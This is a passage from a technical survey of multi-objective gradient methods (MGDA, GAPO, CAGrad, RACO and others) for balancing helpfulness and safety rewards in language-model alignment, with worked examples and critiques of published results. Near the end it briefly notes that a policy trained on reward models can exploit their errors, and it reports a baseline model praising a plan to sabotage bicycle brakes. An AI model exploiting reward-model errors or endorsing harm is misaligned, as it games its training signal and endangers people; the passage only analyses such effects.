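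The preference for short gradients is most damaging when one reward is nearly maximised. Suppose the safety gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length, $(0.1, 0.2)$, while helpfulness can still improve a lot. MGDA now puts 98% of the weight on safety, and the gain on each objective falls from 2.68 to 0.037, so helpfulness improves no faster than safety can. Part of the drop comes from a shorter update, and an optimiser such as Adam would restore much of that length over the following steps. But the direction is also poor, because it is almost perpendicular to the helpfulness gradient. Even for a step of length 1, helpfulness gains only 0.19, down from 1.64.

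If the gradient for one reward is zero, MGDA's whole update is zero. This could easily happen with a rule-based safety reward of 0 or 1. If every response in a GRPO minibatch passes the check, all the safety advantages are zero, so MGDA discards that minibatch's helpfulness gradient. PCGrad would follow it.

MGDA can also discard the longer gradient when the two agree. This happens whenever

$$\cos\phi \ \ge\ \frac{\text{length of the shorter gradient}}{\text{length of the longer gradient}}.$$

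In Fang and colleagues' helpfulness–safety runs, the average cosine between the gradients was about 0.69 early in training. At that cosine, MGDA would give the longer gradient no weight whenever the shorter one was at most 69% as long. The longer gradient's objective would still improve, but only as a side effect of following the shorter gradient. This can also happen with three objectives. *Chebyshev Center-Based Direction Selection for Multi-Objective Optimization and Training PINNs* (2026) gives an example with gradients of length 5, 3 and 1, in which MGDA puts all its weight on the shortest.

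In an experiment outside RLHF, Katrutsa and colleagues trained a small network to detect fraud in 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent, with a separate loss for each class. At the lowest learning rate, MGDA balanced the two classes, classifying 92.5% of each correctly, while ordinary training on the summed loss reached 89.5% on fraud and 98.4% on legitimate transactions. MGDA needed 300 epochs to converge, ten times as many as ordinary training.

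Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, tested MGDA more harshly by treating every training image as its own objective. With 32 images per batch, MGDA reached 32.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 47.7% for the plain average of the gradients. They attribute the gap to MGDA's sensitivity to small gradients, since one image the network has already learned can stall the update for the other 31. Two reward models would seldom stall the update so completely, so the size of this drop is a poor guide to how MGDA would perform in RLHF.

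Correcting for scale may matter more than finding a common improvement direction. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) trained one network to predict many properties of molecules and measured how much worse it did than separate networks. The average shortfall was 178% when they summed the losses, 121% with MGDA, and 78% with a simple baseline that ignores the scale of each loss. Désidéri also encountered the scaling problem early. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* reports that experiments with a later variant showed that scaling was important and led to a modified normalisation.

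MGDA is also sensitive to sampling noise. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) points out that MGDA's guarantee assumes exact gradients, which are often unavailable. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites a 2022 demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge without them. The trainer computes the weights and the gradients from the same batch, so their errors are correlated. For example, a batch that happens to give a short safety gradient also gives safety more weight. Such errors do not cancel out over many batches.

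### Rescaling the gradients first (GAPO)

GAPO divides each gradient by a power of its own length before looking for the shortest average:

$$h_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad v = \alpha h_1 + (1-\alpha) h_2,$$

where $\alpha$ minimises $\|v\|$. With $p = 0$ this is MGDA. Li and colleagues tested $p = 1$, which makes every gradient one unit long, and $p = 2$, which turns a gradient of length 5 into one of length 1/5.

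GAPO provably keeps MGDA's guarantee. Unless the policy is at a Pareto stationary point, $v$ has a positive inner product with every rescaled gradient. The same holds for the original gradients, because dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its direction.

Another theorem describes how GAPO divides the gains. As long as both weights lie strictly between 0 and 1, a very small step satisfies

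$$\frac{\text{gain in } J_1}{\text{gain in } J_2} \ \to\ \frac{\|g_1\|^p}{\|g_2\|^p}.$$

This follows from the equal-gain property, which makes $h_1^\top v$ and $h_2^\top v$ equal. Multiplying $h_i^\top v$ by $\|g_i\|^p$ gives the gain on the original objective $i$. In the example, the helpfulness gradient is 3.2 times as long as the safety gradient, so helpfulness gains 3.2 times as much as safety with $p = 1$ and 10.4 times as much with $p = 2$.

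Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because, like Lu and colleagues, they take a long gradient as a sign that an objective is underdeveloped. But a gradient may be long only because of the reward's scale. With $p = 1$, rescaling a reward doesn't change the direction of the update. With $p = 2$, doubling the helpfulness scores turns the update towards helpfulness, whereas in MGDA it turned the update away from it.

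### What GAPO becomes with two rewards

GAPO's optimisation problem has a trivial answer when there are only two rewards and $p = 1$. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the gradients scaled to length 1. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\alpha u_1 + (1-\alpha)u_2\|^2 = 1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-\cos\phi).$$

Unless the gradients point the same way, $1 - \cos\phi$ is positive, so the expression is smallest when $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is largest. That happens at $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for every angle. **With two rewards and $p = 1$, the minimum-norm weights are always one half each**, and the update is

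$$v = \tfrac12(u_1 + u_2).$$

If the gradients point the same way, every choice of $\alpha$ gives the same update. The angle affects the length of $v$ but not the weights, so GAPO does not shift weight from one reward to the other when they conflict. A trainer can skip the solver and add the two unit gradients.

Several multi-task methods arrive at this direction by other routes. Katrutsa and colleagues look for the shortest average of unit gradients, as GAPO does with $p = 1$, and note that for two gradients it bisects the angle between them. *Towards Impartial Multi-task Learning* requires the update to have equal projections onto all the gradients, which for two also means the bisector. Navon and colleagues treat the tasks as players bargaining over the update, and their solution satisfies

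$$\omega_1 a + \omega_2 d = \frac{1}{\omega_1}, \qquad \omega_1 d + \omega_2 b = \frac{1}{\omega_2}.$$

Weights proportional to $1/\|g_1\|$ and $1/\|g_2\|$ solve both equations, so the bargaining solution again points along the sum of the unit gradients. GradNorm with $\alpha = 0$ gives the same direction once its weights converge.

The case $p = 2$ also simplifies. Putting the rescaled gradients into MGDA's closed form gives

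$$v = \frac{(1 - d/a)\,g_1 + (1 - d/b)\,g_2}{a + b - 2d}.$$

The numerator is the PCGrad update for conflicting gradients, so **when two gradients conflict, GAPO with $p = 2$ moves in the same direction as PCGrad.** When they agree, PCGrad uses their plain sum, while GAPO still subtracts each gradient's projection onto the other. Once the cosine between the gradients reaches the ratio of the shorter gradient's length to the longer one's, GAPO with $p = 2$ drops the shorter gradient, whereas MGDA would drop the longer one.

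| Exponent | Direction when two gradients conflict | Helpfulness gain ÷ safety gain in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p = 0$ | MGDA | 1 |
| $p = 1$ | Sum of unit gradients | 3.2 |
| $p = 2$ | PCGrad | 10.4 |

With three or more rewards, the optimisation can produce unequal weights even at $p = 1$. If a developer adds an identical copy of the helpfulness model, the two copies share a total weight of one half and safety keeps the other half. A plain sum of unit gradients would give helpfulness twice the weight of safety.

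*MOLE* (2022) explains that normalising gradients to unit length makes the update discontinuous where one gradient vanishes, as happens at the best value of either reward. Suppose the policy steps slightly past the point where safety is highest. The safety gradient is tiny on both sides of that point but reverses direction, and normalising scales it up to full length each time. In RLHF, a very short gradient is also likely to be mostly noise, which would then make up half of the sum. *MOLE* multiplies the update by the geometric mean of the two gradients' original lengths, so that steps shrink near such a point. This doesn't improve the direction of the steps, and Adam would partly undo the shrinking.

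### Helpfulness and safety on Mistral-7B

Li and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model with supervised chat training and ran PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The two rewards came from Safe RLHF's published 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models. They compared GAPO with plain MGDA, Safe RLHF and Fast RL, a method that starts with equal weights on the two rewards and adjusts them during training. They scored the results with the same reward and cost models, on 8,210 held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and about 8,550 from HH-RLHF.

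| Method | Helpful (PKU) | Harmless (PKU) | Harmless responses (PKU, %) | Helpful (HH) | Harmless (HH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Safety reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
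| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

GAPO beat MGDA on every measure with either exponent. With $p = 1$, the largest improvement on PKU-SafeRLHF was in harmlessness, which rose by almost 2 points, while helpfulness barely changed. The difference is evidence for correcting the lengths of the gradients. It cannot come from a better response to conflict, because the weights on the unit gradients are always one half. GradNorm also corrects gradient lengths, and a fixed weighted sum could have a similar effect if the ratio of lengths stayed fairly steady.

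The two exponents allow a rough comparison between summing unit gradients and PCGrad, at least for the steps where the gradients conflicted. Summing unit gradients scored 1.1 points better on PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness and 0.2 points worse on helpfulness. One would expect this pattern if the helpfulness gradient was usually longer. But Li and colleagues report one score per method with no spread across training runs, so small differences such as the 0.2 points may not mean anything.

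The large lead over Safe RLHF reflects Safe RLHF's target more than the merits of gradient methods. Safe RLHF's limit was an average cost of zero, which the starting model already met at −1.78. Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on safety therefore fell quickly, leaving little pressure to improve. A stricter limit would have required more safety.

Training on a single reward does not necessarily show the highest score that training can achieve on other prompts. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 on helpfulness, well below MGDA, Fast RL and GAPO, even though the same reward model was used for training and scoring. Many PKU-SafeRLHF prompts invite harmful answers, and behavior that scores well on them may transfer badly to ordinary requests.

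#### Which update did the experiments use?

Li and colleagues' main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, but their appendix gives the parameter update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\big[\alpha_1 L_1 + \alpha_2 L_2\big],$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the original clipped losses. This formula does not divide by the gradient lengths. With $p = 1$, both weights are one half, so the appendix describes an ordinary weighted sum with fixed, equal weights, apart from the separate clipping. With $p = 2$, the formula would put 82% of the weight on the helpfulness gradient in the example pair and lower safety, which contradicts the theorem on common improvement.

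The formula may be a mistake. The same appendix gives the KL term the wrong sign in the safety reward, which would encourage the policy to drift. The sign was probably carried over from Safe RLHF's formula, which was for a cost. Either way, the experiments lack the most useful control, a run with fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If that run matched GAPO, the rescaling would have contributed nothing.

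The lengths themselves may also be inaccurate, because Li and colleagues measured them in the last layer only. With $p = 1$, the only quantity needed from that layer is the ratio of the two gradient lengths. In the example pair, where the cosine is −0.50, the ratio can be wrong by a factor of two before one objective starts to fall. This margin shrinks as the conflict gets stronger, and becomes very small for strong conflicts. Navon and colleagues tried a related shortcut, replacing full gradients with gradients at the network's shared features, and found that it dramatically worsened their method.

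#### GPT-4o as a judge

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, compare each model's answers with the starting model's. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval and safety on 83 prompts from Safe RLHF written to provoke harmful answers. GAPO with $p = 1$ outperformed Safe RLHF and was competitive with the policies trained on a single reward. It also did much better than GAPO with $p = 2$, although the reward models had scored the two almost equally on HH-RLHF.

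This is better evidence than the reward scores, but the samples are small. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. When judging safety, GPT-4o also had to favour answers that follow the user's instructions and, once an answer was safe, look for more helpful information. These criteria penalise a policy that mostly refuses, which makes it easier for GAPO to match the safety-only policy on "safety".

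In one published example, the improvement was only partial. The models were asked for the area of a 20-sided die, and only GAPO with $p = 1$ treated the faces as triangles. The others used the formula for a flat 20-sided polygon. GAPO then made an arithmetic error and gave 43.3 square inches for a die with one-inch edges, when the correct answer is about 8.7.

### Choosing the balance (P-GAPO)

Since MGDA and GAPO offer no way to prefer one reward, Li and colleagues added a version that takes the developer's preferences as weights. P-GAPO drops the minimum-norm problem and moves along

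$$v = \lambda_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 u_2, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1.$$

With two rewards, GAPO at $p = 1$ is the special case in which both preferences are one half. Other preferences weaken the guarantee, because P-GAPO improves both objectives only if

$$\cos\phi \ >\ -\frac{\min(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)}{\max(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)}.$$

With preferences of 0.4 and 0.6, the update improves both rewards as long as the cosine between their gradients is above −0.67. With preferences of 0.2 and 0.8, the cosine must be above −0.25. In the example pair, giving helpfulness a preference of 0.2 lowers the helpfulness reward. A developer who prefers safety this strongly might well accept that, but the update then no longer improves every reward, which was the motivation for MGDA.

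Li and colleagues trained one policy with P-GAPO and one with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards at each of four helpfulness preferences, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. On PKU-SafeRLHF, P-GAPO gave better results at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. They argue that a heavily tilted weighted sum mostly optimises the preferred reward directly, without the complications of balancing rewards.

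P-GAPO and a weighted sum are awkward to compare at matching preferences because P-GAPO applies the preferences to gradients of equal length, while a weighted sum applies them to rewards on whatever scales the models use. For the example pair, a weighted sum with equal weights points in the same direction as P-GAPO with preferences of about 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.24 for safety. A fair comparison would use each method's whole front, but four points give only a rough outline of each.

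Both fronts were clearly better than the one from Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of the helpfulness-only and safety-only policies. But Rewarded Soups takes much less training when a developer wants many balances, because it needs only one run per reward, while P-GAPO and the weighted sum need a new run for every balance.

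## Protecting the worst-served objective (CAGrad)

MGDA gives the developer no control over the balance between rewards. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a multi-task method from 2021, restores some control by keeping the update close to a direction the developer chooses, normally the average gradient. Among all updates within a set distance of that average, it picks the one that maximizes the smallest gain across the rewards.

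### The best update near the average

Let $g_0 = \tfrac12(g_1 + g_2)$. CAGrad solves

$$\max_v\ \min_i\ g_i^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|,$$

where $c$ sets the search radius as a fraction of the average gradient's length.

A direct search over $v$ would have billions of dimensions, so *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* derives a dual problem with one weight per objective. The smaller of two gains is also the smallest weighted average of them, so the inner minimum can run over weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1. Write $g_w = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$. For fixed weights, the best update lies on the edge of the allowed region, in the direction of $g_w$ from its centre. Swapping the maximum and the minimum, which does not change the solution here, leaves

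$$\min_w\ \big[\, g_w^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\| \,\big], \qquad v = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}.$$

The update is the average gradient plus a correction of fixed length, and the weights determine where the correction points.

For the example pair $g_1 = (4,-6)$ and $g_2 = (1,2)$, the average is $(2.5, -2)$, which has length 3.20 and lowers safety by 1.5 per unit of step size. With $c = 0.5$, the correction has length 1.60. The dual problem puts all its weight on safety, so

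$$v = (2.5,\,-2) + 1.60\,\frac{(1,2)}{\sqrt5} \approx (3.22,\,-0.57).$$

This raises helpfulness by 16.3 and safety by 2.1. The table shows the effect of the radius, with every update scaled to length 1.

| Radius $c$ | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain average) | 6.87 | −0.47 |
| 0.2 | 6.30 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.98 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 3.51 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

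As $c$ grows, the second term of the dual problem dominates. The weights then minimise $\|g_w\|$, which is MGDA's problem, and at $c = 10$ the two methods agree to two decimals. CAGrad makes the smallest gain as large as the radius allows, but **it does not guarantee that every objective improves**. In this example the smallest gain is positive only when $c$ exceeds 0.21, so safety still falls slightly at $c = 0.2$.

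### Why the radius stays below 1

If $c$ is below 1, the correction is shorter than the average gradient and cannot reverse it. A small enough step therefore always raises the average objective. For smooth objectives and exact gradients, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of that average. The bound on how long this takes is $1/(1-c^2)$ times the bound for ordinary gradient ascent, or 1.33 times at $c = 0.5$ and 2.8 times at $c = 0.8$. With $c \ge 1$, CAGrad is guaranteed only to reach a Pareto-stationary point, as with MGDA.

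CAGrad has the same stationary points as an equally weighted sum of the objectives. It takes a different path to them, though, and may end at a different one because the objectives of a neural network are not concave.

The anchor also matters when the gradients are exactly opposite. If the helpfulness gradient is $(4,0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-1,0)$, PCGrad and MGDA both produce a zero update. CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ moves by $(0.75, 0)$, half as far as the plain average would, and the safety reward falls.

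On Meta-World's set of 10 robot tasks, CAGrad averaged 83% success over ten runs, against 72% for PCGrad and 49% for an ordinary shared policy. With 50 tasks the figures were 52%, 50% and 36%, and CAGrad's lead over PCGrad was within the noise. An image-classification test with 500 labelled images and two auxiliary objectives gives better evidence for the anchor. MGDA neglected the main task and reached only 49% accuracy, against 67% for the ordinary weighted loss and 68% for CAGrad.

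CAGrad can also save time by computing separate gradients for only some of the tasks. Using 4 of the 10 Meta-World tasks at each step made it twice as fast as PCGrad and lowered its success rate by one point. This does not help with two rewards, because the average gradient and one reward's gradient determine the other reward's gradient, and computing them still takes two backward passes.

### Safety as a limit

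CAGrad treats safety as one more quantity to raise. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots to pursue several objectives, such as speed and low energy use, while keeping costs such as loss of balance below fixed limits. Their method, CoMOGA, turns the objectives into constraints too. In its simplest form it looks for the shortest update that satisfies

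$$g_i^\top v \ \ge\ \lambda_i\, \epsilon\, \|g_i\| \quad \text{for every objective } i,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the maximum step length and $\lambda_i$ is the developer's preference for objective $i$. A step of length $\epsilon$ could raise objective $i$ by at most $\epsilon\|g_i\|$, so each objective must get a set share of its best possible gain. If the resulting vector is longer than $\epsilon$, CoMOGA shrinks it.

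With two rewards and equal preferences, the solution points along the sum of the unit gradients, the same direction as GAPO with $p = 1$. Unequal preferences change how much each objective gains but, unlike in P-GAPO, they cannot make either one fall, to first order.

CoMOGA then adds the safety limits to the same problem. Suppose helpfulness is the only objective and the expected cost must satisfy $J_C \le 0$, as in Safe RLHF. The extra constraint is $J_C - g_2^\top v \le 0$, and the update depends on how much room the policy has:

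- Well inside the limit, the update follows the helpfulness gradient. In the example, a step of length 0.1 raises the cost by about 0.11, which the rule accepts.
- At the limit, the update is the helpfulness gradient with its opposing part removed, in the direction $(5.6, -2.8)$. This is the one-sided projection from PCGrad, without the added safety gradient.
- Over the limit, the rule ignores helpfulness and follows the safety gradient alone.

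Safe RLHF moves between similar regimes by adjusting a multiplier, which lags behind the cost. When Kim and colleagues replaced CoMOGA's constraint step with a multiplier, costs became unstable in walking-robot tasks. When they kept the constraint step but combined the objectives with a weighted sum, the robots stayed within the limits, but their policies covered less of the Pareto front. CAGrad did about as well as CoMOGA on tasks without limits, but generally worse when a multiplier enforced them.

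A language-model version would need a reliable estimate of $J_C$ at every update, since a noisy batch average could switch the method between regimes. Like Safe RLHF, it would limit only the average cost. In the constrained tasks, Kim and colleagues measured step length with the Fisher information matrix, which took 13% to 18% of the time per update for networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. A large model would probably have to use Euclidean length instead. They also warn that refusing to lower any objective may confine the trained policies to a narrow part of the Pareto front.

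### One preference loss per objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of response pairs, without a reward model and without sampling new responses. Its loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ relative to the rejected response $y_l$, compared with a frozen reference model:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

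Here $\Delta_i$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of response $y_i$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference.

The most detailed work on conflict-averse rules for language models uses one DPO loss per objective, mainly because DPO needs no reward-model training or reinforcement learning loop. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, add that explicit reward models can distort the weights a user asks for. DPO also suits these rules because it has no clipped surrogate and every loss has the same form. When training starts from the reference model, every loss also has the same starting value, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

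With DPO, gradient conflict comes directly from the labels. Suppose annotators label the same pairs for both objectives. At the start of training, a pair with the same winner under both contributes the same vector to both gradients, while a pair with opposite winners contributes equal and opposite vectors. If $A$ is the total from the agreeing pairs and $C$ is the total from the others, then

$$g_1 = A + C, \qquad g_2 = A - C, \qquad g_1^\top g_2 = \|A\|^2 - \|C\|^2.$$

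The gradients conflict when the sum of their disagreements is a longer vector than the sum of their agreements, $A$. Training on an equally weighted loss initially follows $A$ alone, because the disagreements cancel.

### Limiting the correction (RACO)

Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, changes CAGrad in two ways. It replaces the plain average with a weighted gradient, $g_0 = \lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the user's weights and add up to 1. It then solves the dual problem as before, but caps each correction weight at the user's weight for that objective:

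$$\tilde w_i = \min(w_i, \lambda_i), \qquad v = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde w_1 g_1 + \tilde w_2 g_2}{\|\tilde w_1 g_1 + \tilde w_2 g_2\|}.$$

This clipping addresses a side effect of protecting the worst-served objective and is unrelated to PPO's clipping of probability ratios. If a user gives quality a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2, CAGrad may produce correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The caps reduce the conciseness weight to 0.2, so quality's share of the correction rises from 30% to 60%. With two objectives, whenever the caps change the correction weights, they move the correction closer to the user's weighting without going past it.

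They have no effect when the correction involves only one objective, because rescaling to the fixed length undoes the cap. This holds for the example pair at any radius below 1, with either equal weights or weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

#### What the theorems support

For smooth losses and any $c$ below 1, Chen and colleagues prove that every limit point of RACO is a stationary point of the weighted loss, and hence Pareto stationary. The proof works for any correction no longer than $c\|g_0\|$, whatever direction RACO chooses. The bound is again proportional to $1/(1-c^2)$ and is tightest at $c = 0$, which is ordinary weighted DPO, so it gives no reason to expect RACO to beat a weighted loss. The proof also assumes exact gradients, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem for minibatches.

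A second theorem shows that, with two objectives and small enough steps, clipping gives a larger guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step than unclipped CAGrad. This is partly because, when the correction lines up with $g_0$, the update approaches $(1+c)g_0$, which is just a longer ordinary weighted step.

In Chen and colleagues' two-parameter example, the objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and disagree about both pairs. After one step, RACO's clipping lowered the weighted loss from 0.46 to 0.39, compared with 0.44 for CAGrad and 0.42 for plain weighted descent. But clipping raised the loss on the lower-weighted objective from 1.41 to 1.51, while CAGrad lowered the loss on both objectives. After 100 steps, the weighted loss was 0.20 for plain weighted descent, 0.22 for RACO and 0.27 for CAGrad.

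#### Summaries

The summarisation experiments used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The summary that human judges preferred won on quality, and the shorter one won on conciseness. The two objectives had different winners in 60% of pairs. Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five different weights on quality, from 0.8 to 0.2. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights on several preference losses without using gradient directions.

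On 2,000 held-out pairs, RACO had the best trade-off curve for both models. With Llama and a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. The measure was the average of

$$\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

for each objective. When the objectives have opposite winners, a pair's two scores always add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses. Both averages can rise only through pairs with the same winner. RACO's joint improvement therefore shows better learning from the pairs on which quality and conciseness agree. It doesn't show that RACO found a way around the disagreements.

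A second experiment avoided this limitation by generating new summaries of 2,000 posts and scoring their quality and faithfulness with separate judge models. RACO again had the better curve for both language models, with the clearest advantage at the most uneven weights. In a separate comparison on summaries, clipping clearly improved on unclipped CAGrad at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 but made less difference near 0.5.

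#### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In the safety experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on BeaverTails, which has separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO generally balanced the two objectives better than either baseline, according to Safe RLHF-style reward and cost models. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO traded a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

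GPT-5.1 also compared the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO beat both baselines on all four models, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%. With equal weights, its win rates ranged from 47.0% to 71.1%. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, RACO won 63.9% and 78.9% of comparisons against the two baselines on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but 47.6% and 45.8% on the instruction-tuned Gemma model.

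These percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, the size of GAPO's safety test, which would give the same standard error of about 5.5 points. If so, only about a third of the comparisons differ from 50% by more than two standard errors, although all of those favour RACO. The radius $c$ gives RACO another advantage in these comparisons, because a weighted DPO loss has no such setting to tune. Chen and colleagues searched for a suitable value and used 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models.

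One published example shows the kind of behaviour the method is meant to produce. It compares responses to a user who announces a plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The responses come from base Gemma models trained with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. The AMoPO model calls it a great plan. The weighted-DPO model warns of trouble, then suggests the owner may be new to bike maintenance. The RACO model tells the user not to do it and recommends talking to the person.

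### Weighting by distance from convergence (MGDA-Decoupled)

RACO needs the user to supply weights. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, instead let the losses determine them. Their method divides each gradient by its loss, finds the MGDA weights for the results, and applies those weights to the original gradients:

$$\min_w \left\| \sum_i w_i \frac{g_i}{L_i} \right\|, \qquad v = \sum_i w_i g_i.$$

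MGDA gives more weight to short gradients, so an objective's weight rises when its gradient is short relative to its loss. If the lowest possible loss is near zero, $L_i/\|g_i\|$ roughly estimates how far the parameters are from the optimum. An objective with a short gradient then gets less weight if its loss is also small, which counteracts MGDA's tendency to concentrate on objectives that have already converged.

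Label noise makes this estimate less reliable. If a quarter of annotators disagree with the rest on each comparison, the expected DPO loss cannot fall below about 0.56, so the objective will look far from convergence however well the policy has learned it.

Applying the weights to the original gradients also removes MGDA's guarantee. If the example pair has a helpfulness loss of 0.3 and a safety loss of 0.6, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and the update is about $(1.26, 1.31)$, which lowers helpfulness by 2.9 per unit of step size. The same weights would improve both objectives if applied to the divided gradients. The method finds a shared descent direction only for some combinations of losses and gradients, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as finding one.

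In a two-parameter test, two losses had the same optimum but very different slopes. MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, MGDA on unit gradients in 319, and equal weights in 1,201, while plain MGDA stalled. Because the optimum is shared, the test measures speed and involves no lasting trade-off.

#### Results against fixed weights

The language-model experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored from 1 to 5 for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. For each quality, Vári-Kakas and colleagues kept every pair of responses with different scores. They trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for one epoch on 49,000 of the prompts. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the highest-scoring UltraFeedback response. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

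| Objective | Gemma: start | Equal weights | MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen: start | Equal weights | MGDA-Decoupled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 | −57.4 | −53.4 | −52.0 |
| Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | −45.2 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 | −61.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 | −54.9 | −51.7 | −51.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights in all eight comparisons, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. It was the only method to significantly improve the starting Gemma model's overall quality, by 2.3 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested significance against the starting model, not against equal weights. On Gemma's helpfulness score, equal weights gained 1.4 points over the starting model, which was not significant, so a further 0.3 points is weak evidence of an improvement. The tests resample prompts, so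 they do not measure variation between training runs. MGDA on unit gradients was worse than equal weights on all four Gemma scores and better on all four Qwen scores.

These experiments do not include plain MGDA, so they cannot show whether dividing by the loss helped. The omission matters because MGDA-Decoupled starts out identical to plain MGDA. All the DPO losses start at $\ln 2$, and dividing by equal losses does not change the weights, so the two methods differ only as the losses diverge.

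They also contained little conflict. Harmlessness was not one of the four objectives, and the preference pairs came from the same pool of responses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues add that DPO pulls every objective towards the same reference model, which makes the gradients more alike, especially at a large $\beta$ such as the 0.5 they used.

### From preference losses to reward models

CAGrad's dual problem and RACO's caps work on any pair of gradients, so a trainer can apply them to separate GRPO or PPO gradients without changing the formulas. The radius has the same effect, and CAGrad may still favour an objective to which the user gave little weight. The user's weights need more care, because two reward models seldom share a scale.

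MGDA-Decoupled's division by the loss does not transfer to GRPO, because the value of GRPO's surrogate loss does not measure progress. A distance to a target reward could replace the loss, as with GradNorm, but nobody has shown that this would preserve the small gains on UltraFeedback.

RACO's measured gains may also not carry over to training with reward models. RACO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, so the share of pairs on which the objectives disagree stays the same throughout training. A policy trained with reward models generates new responses, so that share changes as the policy learns. The policy can also find responses that exploit errors in a reward model, which can't happen with a fixed dataset. The closest test of CAGrad itself is the ORPG study, where CAGrad scored slightly below the plain sum on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

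Policy gradients are also usually noisier than DPO gradients, since they depend on which responses the policy samples. CAGrad is sensitive to this noise because it enlarges the search radius. If the true average gradient has length 1 and sampling adds a perpendicular error of length 3, the measured length is 3.16. With $c = 0.5$, the correction then has length 1.58, which is longer than the true gradient, so CAGrad's guarantee against reversing the average no longer holds. A trainer could estimate the Gram matrix from inner products between gradients computed on separate halves of the minibatch. Independent errors cancel on average in those products, so the estimated lengths would no longer be systematically too large.

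## Resolving conflicts in the advantages, with one backward pass

CAGrad and the other gradient rules need $g_1$ and $g_2$ separately, which usually takes two backward passes. Another group of methods uses less compute and acts earlier, on each response's advantages. In most of these methods, the trainer merges the helpfulness and safety advantages into one number, builds a single clipped surrogate from it and runs one backward pass, as in ordinary training.

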